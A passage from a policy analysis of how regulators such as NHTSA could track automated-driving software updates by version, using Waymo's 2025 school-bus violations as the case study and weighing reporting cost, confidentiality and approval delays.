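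The protocol's main benefit is that the company must choose the test before it sees the new version's results, so it can't drop an inconvenient measure or change the pass mark afterwards. The protocol must also specify what each update is compared with, because of the drift that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations.

A plan for driving software could allow engineers to change how it predicts other road users, as long as the new version drove past no more stopped school buses than the old one in a fixed set of scenarios. This test would probably have stopped Waymo's August 2025 release, but only if the scenarios had included a car waiting long enough to calculate that it was blocking the bus. Driving software also does many more things than an algorithm that reads one kind of scan, so a plan would have to either be very long or leave many behaviours to ordinary review.

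### Which rules would have exposed the school-bus fault

Most of the violations that schools documented were in Texas and Georgia, where California's and other countries' rules did not apply. The table assumes that each set of rules fully applied in both states in autumn 2025.

| Rule | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | No. The cars hit nothing, so there was nothing to report. |
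| NHTSA's information request | Yes, if Waymo also divided the buses met by version. NHTSA has to suspect a fault before it asks. |
| California's data reports | Probably not. A car can pass a bus without braking hard, stopping or crashing. Police notices might have revealed it. |
| UN Regulation 156 | Not by itself. Auditors could see that the prediction method had changed, but not its effect on the road. |
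| EU in-service reporting | Only if the manufacturer had recognised the violations as a serious safety problem. |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Possibly. It covers traffic offences, but the detailed reporting rules are not yet in force. |
| China's update controls | Only if a test before approval had included the right situation. |
| A plan of the FDA's kind | Only if the agreed tests had included the right situation. |

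By contrast, the standing order covers many of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, even when the damage is minor, because the robotaxi is the only vehicle involved. A regulator could therefore notice the behaviour from a few reports. But to tell whether a release had made it worse, the regulator would need to know how many such barriers the cars had encountered on each version.

### Confidentiality, cost and speed

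Companies have legitimate secrets. A competitor could learn from a detailed change log which problems a company had solved and how, and each version's mileage in each city could reveal plans for expansion. Counts of events and exposure reveal much less. The invented school-bus comparison above, for example, contains six raw numbers and no information about how the software works. A developer could publish arbitrary codes for its releases and tell the regulator which release each code refers to. Researchers could then group crashes by release without learning what the engineers had changed.

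The existing order is inexpensive by industry standards. NHTSA estimates that its 106 reporting companies and a few newcomers will file 9,574 reports a year, at a cost of $2.4 million in staff time, or about $250 per report.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the United States, considers this far too low because companies must also review crashes that turn out not to be reportable. It cites an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate reporting scheme. If companies spent two hours on each, the extra cost at NHTSA's hourly rate would be about $4.5 million a year. The cost could be higher because the order defines notice more broadly and driver assistance is becoming more common. The Alliance wants to end reporting for driver assistance altogether.

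Much of this cost comes from investigating individual crashes in cars that other people own. A robotaxi operator already knows where its cars are and what software they run, so adding up miles by version should take little extra work. Counting encounters with school buses is harder, because someone has to check the method used to detect them. A regulator could require such counts for only a few important behaviours.

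The Alliance also argues that the data don't support valid comparisons because they lack context such as vehicle numbers and mileage. The data do lack that context, but this is as much a reason to collect mileage as to collect fewer crash reports. The Alliance says it would support a single national database of objective data if states and cities could no longer impose their own reporting rules.

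Requiring approval before release can delay a correction. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, a 30-day wait for permission to send out the school-bus correction might have led to another six violations in that city alone. Reporting a release on the day it goes out doesn't cause this delay. A regulator that requires prior approval could let developers release urgent corrections immediately and review them afterwards.

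Disclosure, like recalls, can make the developers that search most carefully for safety problems look the most dangerous. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring every company to search in the same way, or by checking a random sample of recordings themselves. In May 2026, NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of the crash reports, saying that verification would delay the reports and that the agency already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

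Independent analysts can find serious errors in official figures if they can get the data. Quality Control Systems Corp. did so in the Autosteer dispute after suing NHTSA for the data. In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash statistics Tesla publishes for its Full Self-Driving system, as Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reported. If developers disclosed events and miles for each version, independent analysts could check such figures themselves.

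A change log would also make it harder for developers to fix safety faults without disclosing them. A developer may find that a release made its cars worse, correct the fault in the next update and decide that it was not serious enough for a recall. When commenters raised over-the-air corrections, NHTSA replied that recall procedures already record how companies carry them out, but those procedures cover only corrections that become recalls. A log of every safety-related change, with the version before and after, would include the rest, though regulators would learn little from a vague entry such as "improved behaviour near buses" without event rates.

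NHTSA plans to make its standing order a permanent regulation and could use the change to require more precise version names and mileage. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate planned rule on assessing automated driving, which is to include measures for predicting and tracking safety. The administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

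NHTSA also wants federal rules to replace what it calls a patchwork of state requirements. If that happens before the federal order requires mileage reporting, regulators could lose the mileage data that California has just started to require.
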